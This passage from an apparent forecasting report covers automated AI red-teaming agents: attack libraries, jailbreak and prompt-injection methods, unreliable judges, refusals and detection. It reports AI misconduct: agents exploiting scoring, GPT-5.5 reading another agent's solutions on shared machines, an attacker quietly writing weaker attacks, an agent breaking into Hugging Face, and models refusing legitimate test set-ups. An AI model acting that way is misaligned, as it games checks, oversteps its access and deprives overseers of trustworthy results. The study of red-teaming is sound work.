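| CyberGym | 22.6% | 31.5% | 37.3% |

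Memory added more than the newer model on every test except finding flaws. The BountyBench scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 tasks. Memory would then have added two successes at finding flaws and the newer model three, a difference too small to mean much. Being able to run an attack and see the result mattered more than either change. Without that feedback, Co-RedTeam's score on Cybench fell from 59.1% to 17.5%.

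He and colleagues also followed performance over a long sequence of CyberGym tasks. A fixed memory based on security databases and expert experience helped at first, but the agent soon stopped improving. Agents that kept adding their own experience continued to improve, and one that started with an empty memory gradually caught up with those that had expert material. This is consistent with RedCodeAgent's result. Human experience gives an agent a head start, but the agent can replace much of it if it has enough similar tasks to practise on.

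### Storing explanations instead of attacks

If a stored attack fails against a new version of a product, the tester can't tell whether the developer has fixed the weakness or the attack just doesn't suit the new version. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by storing explanations. Each entry states why an attack worked, what condition made it possible, and what evidence would refute the explanation. An entry might say that an attack succeeded because the target didn't check who was giving an instruction, and evidence that the target did check would refute it.

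The system commits to an explanation before it designs the attack, so it can't make one up to fit the result. It then compares the target's actions with the explanation and records whether they support it. An entry joins the final library only after at least three confirmations, including a successful attack, and only if

(*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2) ≥ 0.6

where *c* is the number of confirmations and *n* the number of tests with a clear result. Three confirmations in four tests give 0.67, which is enough, but three in five give 0.57, which isn't.

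Mao and colleagues then froze the library and allowed one attack on each unseen case. The targets were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running on models from MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The system succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method. It had made fewer attempts than any rival while building its library, so extra attempts do not explain its higher success rate.

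Much of the apparent advantage of storing explanations comes from using a better model. The system ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while its rivals used Qwen 3.7 Max to develop their attacks. When the researchers repeated one part of the test with Qwen 3.7 Max for everyone, the system's average lead over the best of four rivals across three benchmarks fell from 12.3 points to 3.9. The model therefore accounted for about two thirds of the lead in that part of the test.

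The researchers also report results for a version "without memory", whose success rate was 3.9 points lower on average. Despite its name, that version still had a library, but it accepted an explanation after one success rather than after repeated confirmation. The difference therefore measures the value of checking entries, and the system might do much worse with no library at all. Removing the requirement to state what would refute an explanation lowered the success rate more, by 13.4 points on average.

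Another of their tests shows why success during practice is a poor measure of a library. A separate agent reviews the library every ten rounds for problems such as weak explanations and attacks that exploit the scoring. In one setting, removing this reviewer lowered success during practice only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on unseen cases fell by 17.8 points.

### Improving attack methods by experiment

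The agents in *Claudini* (2026) write no attacks themselves. They do the work of a researcher who develops programs that generate attacks. These programs need access to the inner workings of the target model, so they suit developers and open-weight models better than outsiders attacking a commercial service. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It reads the code and results of existing methods.
2. It proposes a new method and writes the program.
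3. It runs the program within a fixed computing budget.
4. It studies the score, adds the method to the library and starts again.

The library began with 33 methods from earlier research. Claude Opus 4.6 used them to develop a method that broke an open-weight safeguard model on 80% of 40 unseen requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. A second, independent run reached 75%. In another experiment, the agent developed methods on three small models. The best of these methods then succeeded in every case against a much larger model that its developers had hardened against prompt injection. The best earlier method had succeeded in 82% of cases, even after automatic tuning.

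More attempts do not explain the improvement. The researchers gave a standard tuning program 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods, or 2,500 in all. Claude beat the best of those results by its sixth experiment.

The researchers then removed all but one of the 33 methods to see how much the agents relied on earlier human work. The scores below measure how far an attack was from forcing the target to produce a chosen text, so lower is better.

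| Agent's model | All 33 methods | One method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Both agents did much worse. Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.5 under equal conditions, but GPT-5.5 with the library beat Opus without it, so a good library made up for a weaker agent in at least this case.

The gap probably understates the value of human work, because the agents could still use the internet. Opus 4.6 found another published method online and used it. GPT-5.5 discovered that a Claude agent was running experiments on the same computers, read its solutions and tried to build on them, so the researchers had to stop the run and resume from an earlier point. Anyone who tests a capable agent without memory has to make sure that it can't get the same information elsewhere. The researchers also removed the earlier methods' code and results, and a stronger starting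 point, all together, so the test does not show which of these helped most.

Most of the progress came from combining parts of known methods and adjusting their settings. One design had 46 variants that differed only in their settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stuck search moving again, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new kind of method. They suspect their set-up was part of the reason, because the agent could only test complete attacks, whereas a human researcher can try out half-formed ideas and examine why they fail.

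The lack of new ideas matters less for forecasting parity than it may seem, because much human research also combines earlier work, and the combinations in this experiment beat everything in the library. A red team that mainly applies known methods could hand over a lot of work to such an agent. But the experiment gives little reason to expect agents to keep progressing at the same rate if people stop publishing new methods. It supports forecasting an early date for agents to beat the best known attacks, but is much weaker evidence about when they will find new kinds of weakness.

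Long runs also produced misleading scores. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude had run out of legitimate improvements and started to exploit the scoring, for example by exceeding the length limit for attacks. Its practice scores improved greatly, but its results on unseen requests did not.

### The comparison needed to credit memory

A test of memory should run the same model with and without the memory and give both versions the same total computing budget, including the attempts spent building the memory. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent makes 10 independent attempts at each of 50 targets, with a 5% chance of success on each attempt. It would succeed on about 40% of the targets. Its developer lets it practise 500 times on other targets to build a library, then reports that the library raised its success rate to 64%. Spending those 500 attempts on the original targets,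 10 more for each, would also have raised the rate to about 64% without a library.

| Version | Practice attempts | Attempts per target | Total attempts | Targets broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 0 | 10 | 500 | 20 of 50 |
| Library | 500 | 10 | 1,000 | 32 of 50 |
| No library, equal total | 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 32 of 50 |

With 20 attempts per target, the agent without a library has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of breaking each one, which eliminates the library's entire gain. The library would still be worth building if it kept working on 500 more targets of the same kind. The practice would then equal one extra attempt per target, and the agent without a library would succeed only 43% of the time with 11 attempts. The value of a library therefore depends on how many targets it keeps working on.

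Published results show the same risk of crediting memory with the effect of extra attempts. In tests by Guo and colleagues, retries raised the success rates of four other attack methods by 4 to 12 points, about as much as memory raised RedCodeAgent's. *Strategist* (2026) separates the two effects in general-purpose agents. The full system scored 78.7% across ten benchmarks. It scored 65.4% with the same ten rounds of revision but no library, and 39.4% with one round and no library. Someone comparing only the first and last figures would credit the library with 39 points, although the extra rounds account for 26 of them.

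*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) provides one of the cleanest results for jailbreaking. Two versions of an agent, one without memory, had up to 80 attempts at each of the same 150 goals. The version without memory achieved 108 goals. The full version achieved 106 of those and 34 others, for a total of 140 (93%). If memory made no difference, aSplit this lopsided would arise by chance about once in 50 million tests. Choosing memories at random also greatly reduced performance, so the agent was benefiting from relevant entries, not just from having more text.

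A good result on new requests is still weaker evidence than a good result on a new target, because an agent may learn what works against one model and reuse it on hundreds of different requests. Mao and colleagues tested this by moving libraries between target models. On average, a transferred library achieved 88% of the success rate of one built on the target itself, but the results varied widely. Against MiniMax's model, entries from attacks on DeepSeek's model had an 87% success rate, compared with 76% for entries from attacks on MiniMax's model itself. Against Moonshot's model, entries from attacks on MiniMax's model reached only 43%, compared with 71% for entries from attacks on Moonshot's.

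### Memory compared with better models

There is little sign yet that memory helps less as models improve. We would expect it to if memory were only a substitute for a better model. *ASPIRE* (2026) tested four attacking models with and without lessons from earlier runs, and reports gains of 7.4% and 5.6% even for Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) separates a library built in advance from notes the agent takes during the test. Removing either one made attacks less successful with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

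Knowledge of the current target may matter more than experience with earlier ones. The agent in *ASPIRE* also maps the ways it can interact with its target, and it found no working attacks when the researchers removed this map.

The Co-RedTeam results allow a rough estimate of how many months of progress memory is worth. On Cybench, memory raised the odds of success from even to about 1.44 to 1. If the odds halve whenever a task doubles in length, that is equivalent to handling tasks about 1.44 times as long, or roughly half a doubling. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, this is about two and a half months of progress. The same calculation gives about three months for CyberGym and five and a half for the exploitation tasks in BountyBench. These gains would bring a forecast date forward once, but would not make the trend steeper unless memory systems kept improving too.

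Speed may be a larger benefit when a red team repeats similar tests. Anvil's strategy library made one evaluation about eight times as fast, which would let a developer test many more versions of its safeguards before a release. But a faster evaluation may not find anything the slower one would have missed.

### How quickly a library ages

A library loses value as developers repair the weaknesses recorded in it. Mao and colleagues measured this by writing a repair for each family of weaknesses their system had found on one benchmark. When they replayed the attacks against the repaired agents, the success rate fell from 76% to 35%. If each new release cut the success rate of an unchanged library by the same proportion, the rate would fall to 16% after the second release and 7% after the third.

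Real libraries may go out of date more slowly, because developers rarely have such a precise list of what to fix. But a developer's own red team exists to supply that list, so its library should go out of date faster than an outsider's private notes. For example, a library of GPT-Red's attacks would have lost much of its value once OpenAI trained its models on them.

Variety offers some protection. One defence cut AutoRedTeamer's success rate from 82% to 39%, while PAIR, one of the methods in its toolbox, fell from 60% to 7% on its own. Removing old entries also helps because it stops an agent from wasting attempts on them. Explanations may stay useful longer than specific attacks, since an agent can use them to design new ones. But Mao and colleagues did not let their system search again after the repairs, so their test measured how much a frozen library loses, not how quickly an active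 agent could rebuild it.

Memory gives an agent an advantage, but the agent has to keep updating it. It is most valuable when targets are similar and change slowly, and least valuable against a newly hardened model. A test of parity should account for the prior experience of both the agent and the human experts. Experts bring years of experience to a test, so making the agent start with an empty memory would underestimate it. But the test would overestimate the agent if its library came from months of practice on a system the experts were seeing for the first time.

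## Testing which bottlenecks are real

Critics used to object that attack agents started every session from scratch, but strategy libraries have largely fixed this. They still object that an agent's own model may refuse the work, that the agent may repeat one attack endlessly or trust a faulty judge, and that its many attempts may alert the target's owner. If any of these problems is real and persistent, extrapolating trends will give dates that are too early. But allowing extra time for a problem that developers have already solved will give a date that is too late.

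A forecaster can ask three questions about each supposed bottleneck. What evidence shows that it limits agents? Has any system got past it in 2026? Would more computing power or a better model remove it? In the ratings below, a bottleneck is binding if the evidence for it is good and no system has clearly overcome it. It is weakening if some systems have partly overcome it, and unsupported if little evidence shows that it limits current agents.

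### Attacker models that refuse the work

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write an attack often looks like one. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Newer models refuse too. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that takes a goal in plain language, chooses among more than 45 attack methods, runs them and scores the results. Dheekonda says in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the model directing the agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because it classified the tester's goal as harmful. To test Meta's Llama Scout, the researchers therefore used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge.

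The choice of attacking model can make a large difference. *DeepSeek vs OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026) describes a test by the company Humanbound, in which two models tried to trick a customer-support bot into refunding nonexistent orders. Each model completed two runs of 97 conversations, with up to eight turns per conversation. Humanbound counted the false refunds from the bot's action log, so the count did not depend on a judge's opinion. It also counted the attacker's messages whose last paragraph began with a phrase such as "I can't".

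| Attacker and run | False refunds | Messages resembling a refusal | Conversations with such a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, first | 7 of 97 | 57 of 776 | 48 |
| OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, second | 10 of 97 | 45 of 776 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, first | 41 of 97 | 1 of 580 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, second | 50 of 97 | 0 of 776 | 0 |

These figures show that open refusals account for little of the gap. If all 17 of gpt-6-luna's successes came from the 112 conversations without a refusal, its success rate in those was 15%, compared with 9% overall and 47% for DeepSeek. If the other conversations would have succeeded at the same rate without refusals, removing every refusal would close only about a sixth of the gap.

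The count may miss subtler forms of reluctance. Humanbound noticed that gpt-6-luna sometimes undermined its attack by reminding the bot to confirm the order first. Humanbound also suggested that the model's style was less forceful and that it wrote some messages as if it were the bot, but tested none of these explanations. DeepSeek ran on two different hosting services, which could explain some of the difference between its two runs.

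Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, also found that refusals were only part of the problem. In one arrangement, a separate session of the same model wrote the next attack. In the other, the session that had just resisted an attack wrote it. Using the resisting session raised refusals from 13.9% to 47.8% of tasks and lowered the attack success rate from 63.2% to 46.2%. One set-up with GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of the time, yet its success with direct requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. The model was apparently writing weaker attacks without openly refusing. Kang and colleagues call this consistent with holding back, but do not claim to know the cause. Testers who only count refusals will underestimate how much an attacker's safety training affects its results.

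Reluctance matters less when attempts are cheap. At the two models' average success rates, gpt-6-luna would need about seven times as many independent conversations as DeepSeek to have the same chance of getting at least one false refund. Each conversation cost less than half a cent, so the extra attempts would cost a few cents.

Developers can avoid the problem by switching off the attacking model's safeguards, as Anthropic does for Anvil. Outsiders can use or adapt an open-weight model. *ADVERSA* reports training one to attack in about ten hours on a single A100 chip, although the model still refused occasionally.

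Defenders have the same option. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Taggart Tech's *Shiny, Sharp Objects*, a commercial model refused to analyse the attacker's activity, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that such restrictions could drive customers from American companies to Chinese rivals.

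A more capable model will not necessarily refuse less, since its developer may also have given it more safety training. But open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, so refusals are more likely to delay parity than to prevent it for outsiders who cannot get permission to use a closed model.

### Lack of variety

Reinforcement learning encourages an attacker to repeat whatever has worked. OpenAI's 2024 paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to reward variety as well. The researchers first had a language model write a long list of different goals and trained an attacker to pursue them. The attacks looked varied by the usual measures, but the attacker still relied on a few tactics, so the researchers based the reward for variety on style and tactics.

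Other trained attackers still had this problem in 2026. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, PISmith and RL-Hammer, as each tried to hijack a small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282. Zorz reported on the study in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* on 20 November 2026.

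The researchers then trained copies of the model to resist one collection or the other, and repeated the whole procedure with a second small model, Llama-8B. They tested each copy on 40 new tasks with three attacks not used in its training. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked. PISmith's collection was larger for both models.

| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
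|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good examples | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, copying good examples | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. Even that gap would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two defences were equally good. Zorz notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that thousands of extra successes did not help the defender, and weaker evidence that they made the defence worse.

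This is probably because many of the extra attacks reworded the same few ideas. Both attackers had some incentive to vary their output, but that incentive depended on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker could pass the variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

*PIPETTE* rewards new ideas instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and a program reduces these descriptions to a small set of basic strategies. A grader then scores each new attack from 0 to 1 according to how fully the known strategies explain it. The attacker earns an extra reward of

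success × (1 − explained score)

where success is 1 or 0. A working attack that scores 0.9 earns only 0.1, one that scores 0.2 earns 0.8, and a failed attack earns nothing however original it is. The program updates the set of strategies regularly and keeps the old ones, so the attacker cannot earn the reward again by returning to an earlier idea.

On Qwen3-4B, the strategies in RL-Hammer's collection explained an unseen family of attacks with an average score of about 0.2, and further training barely raised that score. *PIPETTE*'s collection scored about 0.6. In the final tests, attackers that revised their injections over about 250 tries hijacked agents trained with *PIPETTE* in at most 10% of the 40 tasks. But the researchers had also improved the defender's training, so this result does not isolate the effect of variety.

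More computing power alone is unlikely to make attacks more varied, because an attacker with the wrong reward will use it to produce more copies of the same attacks. A better reward helps, and a better model that can reason about why an attack failed may help too. But Anvil, which relies on such reasoning, still used a narrower range of strategies than people did. Lack of variety is becoming less of a bottleneck for finding severe attacks, but it is a more serious one for finding weaknesses that a human crowd would miss.

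### Errors by automatic judges

Judges can flag harmless answers or miss harmful ones. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 answers that three people had labelled. One judge was a purpose-built classifier, and the other three were small general-purpose models. The last column shows the attack success rate each judge would report for the same answers, calculated from Gao's figures.

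| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

A change of judge could therefore turn a 53% success rate into 3%. It can also reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which attacks succeeded 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% against Claude Haiku, according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 36% for Sonnet and 64% for Haiku.

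*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. It collected more than 6,000 human labels of answers to harmful requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, widely used judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. The judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong, so agreement between them did not guarantee accuracy.

Two audits of other 2026 judges were much more favourable. The judge in *RedDarwin* (2026) agreed with one human annotator on 95 of 100 answers and with another on 96. In *SynChain* (2026), a judge that read logs of an agent's actions agreed with people on 96 of 100 runs, and all four errors were false alarms.

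The results differ partly because the samples differed. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. A judge can agree with people on nearly all answers and still have poor precision. Suppose it correctly dismisses 950 refusals and flags 50 other answers as harmful, but only ten are. It agrees with people on 960 of 1,000 answers, but four in five of its reported successes are false. Newer judges may also be better, as Gao's judges and those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were older or smaller models.

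False alarms favour whichever side makes more attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a person who makes ten attempts at an unbreakable target has about a 10% chance of an apparent success, while an agent that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance. In a contest scored by scenario, the agent would seem far ahead although neither side had broken anything. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in practice. In one comparison, an attack that sampled many answers looked best but came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

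The rule for counting successes can distort a reported success rate as much as the judge's errors can. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 85% against Llama Scout, but list only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 partial ones among 674 attacks, which together make 62%. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" in their results divided by the 674 attacks. If each finding came from a different attack, 152 of them must have come from answers that their own system classed as refusals. They acknowledge that automatic judges can misclassify answers or exaggerate severity, and their software lets a person correct the verdict.

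Judge error is no longer a serious obstacle where a log records whether a refund, a file transfer or an intrusion took place, but it still is for specialist content such as biology. The human labels in these studies don't establish whether an answer would work. Annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, marked a model's willingness to help and ignored technical mistakes. A better model may be a better judge, but specialists would need to confirm it, and none of these studies compared a judge with a panel of specialists. More attempts would make the problem worse unless the judge's precision also improved.

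### Query volume and detection

An agent that needs many attempts may be noticed before it succeeds. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided commercial models partly because harmful requests often led to account suspensions. The attacker's log from the July break-in at Hugging Face contains more than 17,000 events. In *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), researchers describe the agent as noisy and stoppable, although it had reached four accounts by then.

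Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure gets the attacker blocked permanently with probability *d*. The chance of succeeding before a block is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The table compares an expert with a 20% chance of success per attempt to an agent with a 1% chance. Both can make any number of attempts until the block.

| Chance that a failure leads to a block | Expert | Agent |
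|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 96% | 50% |
| 10% | 71% | 9% |

The top row describes a developer testing its own system, who can let the agent continue. The other rows describe an outsider. OffSec's *Knowing what not to attack* makes a similar point about agents that hack networks: they can easily run many actions in parallel, which makes wide probing attractive, but only if the attacker can risk the noise being detected.

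People also rely on volume. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* recorded 1,636 successful attacks on one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 112,513 chats, or about one in 69. A crowd attacking a monitored commercial product like this would also attract the defender's attention. Agents don't always need more attempts than people. In Anthropic's test on hidden reasoning, Anvil needed far fewer requests than the experts to get a first substantial leak.

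Paying for more attempts does not help an outside attacker who risks being blocked, but using a better model does. In the bottom row of the table, raising the agent's success rate from 1% to 10% per attempt would raise its chance of succeeding before a block from 9% to 53%. For now, query volume limits agents that attack well-monitored systems from outside but does not limit a developer's own tests, so forecasts for the two should have different dates.

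### Long conversations, images and unfamiliar systems

Early attack agents often drifted from their goals in long conversations. The attacker in *ADVERSA* did so during exchanges of up to ten rounds. It had been trained only on single messages, so the drift was a problem with one system's training and is weak evidence of a general limit.

Later agents have handled much longer tasks. Dreadnode's agent succeeded on every goal it tried against Llama Scout using a method that builds up an attack over several turns. This took an average of 9.4 trials per goal, compared with 25.4 for a method that searched through many alternative prompts. Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so this result is weak evidence about strong targets, but Anvil's hacking tasks ran to thousands of messages against current ones. Conversation length is therefore no longer much of a reason to forecast a later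 date.

There is less evidence about images. ARTEMIS struggled with a graphical interface in the Stanford study, and OpenAI concedes that GPT-Red has had less training on images. Dheekonda and colleagues' software includes attacks that combine images, sound and text, but their Llama Scout test used only text. No published test in 2026 compares agents with human experts on multimodal attacks. The claim that images hold agents back is therefore unsupported, though nobody has refuted it.

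Unfamiliar systems are harder because the attacker must work out where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a test in which the company AISLE Security showed eight models code containing flaws that Claude Mythos had found. All eight identified one flaw, but only one fully recovered the second. AISLE argues that cheaper models can recover much of the same analysis once software narrows the search. If so, better models and human experts get part of their advantage from narrowing the search.

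Models are getting better at attacking unfamiliar targets. OpenAI's latest models solved the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, which had no deliberately planted way in. But GPT-Red practised on a simulation before it attacked the vending machine. Dheekonda says skilled people are still better at attacks with little precedent, long-range reasoning, new combinations of exploits, and social engineering that depends on context. This is an informed opinion, since Dreadnode has not formally compared its agent with experts, and the Zero Energy result makes the claim about long-range reasoning less convincing. Unfamiliarity is best treated as a bottleneck that is weakening.

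### Choosing what harm to look for

In every test where an agent has matched or beaten people at finding jailbreaks or prompt injections, someone had already chosen the harm. A trained attacker depends especially on that choice. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) warns that an attacker trained with a typical content-safety model may learn only to provoke swearing, even if the safety model can detect other harms. The researchers therefore use an explicit list of goals, which someone still has to write, and keep some of them out of training to check whether the attacker can pursue harms it has not practised.

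General lists of harms leave out some that matter in particular industries. Domyn (2026), an AI company that works on finance, argues that the danger there often comes from requests that sound professional but involve misconduct or a regulatory grey area. The company built its own financial tests because checking only whether a model refuses obviously harmful requests would miss these.

OpenAI's 2024 work showed that writing a long list of possible harms is easy to automate. Deciding which ones deserve a week of testing is more difficult, because it depends on who will use the product, what they could lose and what risks its owner will accept. An agent could learn some of this from company documents and past incidents, and a better model would probably make better use of that information. But the final decision about acceptable risk is partly a matter of values, so a more capable model would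 not settle it.

Dheekonda and colleagues left the choice of what to probe to a person and did not test whether their agent selects attack strategies as well as an expert. Evidence of an agent doing the whole job is hard to find, but so are experiments in which one tried and failed. Researchers could give agents and experts the same new product, ask each for a ranked list of harms to test, and later compare the lists with the failures users reported. Until someone does this, a forecaster should treat the choice of threat as a binding constraint on the whole-job version of parity. It has no effect on versions in which a person sets the goals.

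### Checking and repairing what agents find

Dreadnode's agent produced its 573 findings in about three hours and rated 232 of them critical. If a specialist spent 15 minutes on each finding, checking them all would take about 143 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Help Net Security suggests that the valuable human skill will be deciding which findings are real risks and which are mistakes by the scoring software.

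By November 2026, reviewers for Anthropic's disclosure programme had yet to examine 31,590 of the flaws that Claude suspected in open-source software. Clearing this backlog at their recent pace of roughly 840 a month would take just over three years.

Repair is even slower. Maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws reported to them, and the number of fixes had risen by 208 since August. At that pace, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take four or five years, even if nobody reported another flaw. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some reports will turn out not to need a fix and maintainers have had little time to address the recent ones. But maintainers also spend time on false alarms, as curl's did.

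AI can help both with reviewing attacks and with fixing the weaknesses they expose. Sorting findings by underlying strategy, as *PIPETTE* does, could let a reviewer deal with hundreds of similar attacks at once. Developers can also train a model directly on the attacks an agent finds, as OpenAI did with attacks from GPT-Red, without repairing each weakness by hand.

Defensive training can damage the model, so someone also has to check the model afterwards. In the *PIPETTE* study, Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before any defensive training, but only 15% or 16% after training by the copying method, depending on which attacker's collection the researchers used. *PIPETTE*'s own method caused no such drop on Qwen3-4B, which completed 62% of ordinary tasks before training and 65% after.

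Checking and repair limit how much safety a developer gains from attack agents. They have less effect on the date of parity, because a backlog does not make an agent worse at finding weaknesses. They would matter only in a test that counted the time needed to confirm each side's findings, where false reports like those ARTEMIS made would count against the agent. Using more computing power to search would lengthen the backlog, while better models could shorten it by confirming findings and writing fixes that maintainers trust.

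### Whether people's advantage will last

The best reason to keep human experts is that their mistakes differ from those of models. When the same model attacks and judges, as in the Llama Scout test, it may overlook a kind of harm in both roles, and adding judges will not help if they overlook it too. People also try approaches that automated tests neglect. Microsoft found that AI agents negotiating prices resisted conventional pressure but gave in to some whimsical invented claims. It reports that red teams had not tested such claims comprehensively, although people do come up with them. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, calls public red-teaming competitions a unique way to assess AI systems' security under attack.

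One argument that human red teamers' advantage is temporary is that earlier claims about it failed quickly. Anvil beat the best bounty entries on severity only two years after OpenAI described automated attackers as repetitive or ineffective. Another argument is that several supposed human strengths, such as long-range planning, are general abilities that developers are trying to improve for other reasons, so agents benefit even if nobody designs them for red teaming.

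The disagreement is about where the human advantage comes from. Better models should remove it if it comes from general ability. But if people lead because they meet new kinds of product before anyone has recorded attacks on them, the advantage may disappear for each product and return with the next. Suppose a new kind of product appears every year, and agents need six months of published attacks to catch up on it. People would lead on the newest product half the time, however far behind they were on older ones. A better model could shorten the six months to weeks, and an agent that explored new products by itself could remove the delay.

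The evidence suggests that most of the human experts' advantage is temporary where the goal is fixed and the result is easy to check. It does not yet justify leaving people out of choosing which threats to test or assessing harms that require specialist knowledge. A developer can cover both tasks by having experts test its newest products and check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including those on answers rated harmless.

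In the table, "developer" means a company testing its own system, and "outsider" means someone with an ordinary user's access.

| Bottleneck | Evidence that it limits agents | Got past it in 2026? | Would compute or a better model remove it? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, developer | Safeguards block the attacker if left on | Yes, by switching them off | Neither is necessary | Unsupported |
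| Refusals, outsider | Some models refuse or write weaker attacks | Partly, with open-weight models | Better open-weight models would help | Weakening |
| Lack of variety | Trained attackers reuse a few strategies | Partly | Better rewards help more than compute | Weakening |
| Judge error, actions in a log | Few errors in one audit | Yes | Mostly solved already | Unsupported |
| Judge error, specialist content | Judges disagree widely, even on general harms | Not shown | A better judge might, but more attempts add false alarms | Binding |
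| Query volume, developer | None | Yes | Neither is necessary | Unsupported |
| Query volume, outsider | Suspensions and visible intrusions | Not shown on well-monitored systems | A better model would help, but more attempts would not | Binding |
| Long conversations | One attacker drifted off its goal | Yes | Better models largely have | Unsupported |
| Images | One 2025 failure, no direct comparison | Untested | Probably, with training | Unsupported |
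| Unfamiliar systems | Agents do better with hints or a description | Partly | A better model probably would | Weakening |
| Choice of threat | People set the goals in the main tests | Not shown | Only in part, since it involves values | Binding |
| Checking and repair | Years of backlog at current rates | Partly, for AI models | Better models would help, but more searching adds work | Binding for safety, not for parity |

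## Turning the evidence into dated probabilities

Several forecasts about AI hacking have already passed their deadlines, and some of the best documented were too cautious. A forecaster should first study those errors, then start from the closest published comparison and adjust for the trend and the bottlenecks. The final forecast should state a probability, a date, and the results that would change it.

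### How earlier forecasts turned out

Few public forecasting questions on AI hacking have resolved, and the most useful set comes from a survey rather than from prediction sites such as Metaculus or Manifold. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict that year's AI progress, and 421 answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with what happened. The best score on Cybench, the collection of hacking puzzles, was 35% at the time of the survey. The median respondent expected it to reach 62% by the end of the year, and it reached 82%. In logits, the score rose almost twice as much as the median respondent expected.

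Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The median respondent also overestimated progress on a software engineering test, predicting a score of 88% when the result was 81%. General pessimism therefore does not explain why they underestimated progress on hacking. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote. Some called the puzzles hard without extrapolating the existing trend, while others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny.

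Other questions in the survey used OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. Both ratings rose. A question about persuasion never resolved, because OpenAI dropped that category in April. A parity forecast that relies on one company's severity scale could also go unresolved if the company drops the scale.

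The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made longer-range forecasts. Its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicted Cybench scores and a "hacking horizon" for the best internal model at the leading US AI company. The horizon is the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time without taking longer or costing more than a top professional team of five. Task length is measured by how long that team takes.

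The Cybench forecast came true early. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, both that model and Claude Opus 4.6 had a 100% success rate on a single attempt. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, but Dean had allowed ten attempts per task.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, around the start of 2025 | Cybench at 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
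| Survey, around the start of 2025 | 60% chance that OpenAI raises its cybersecurity rating | It did |
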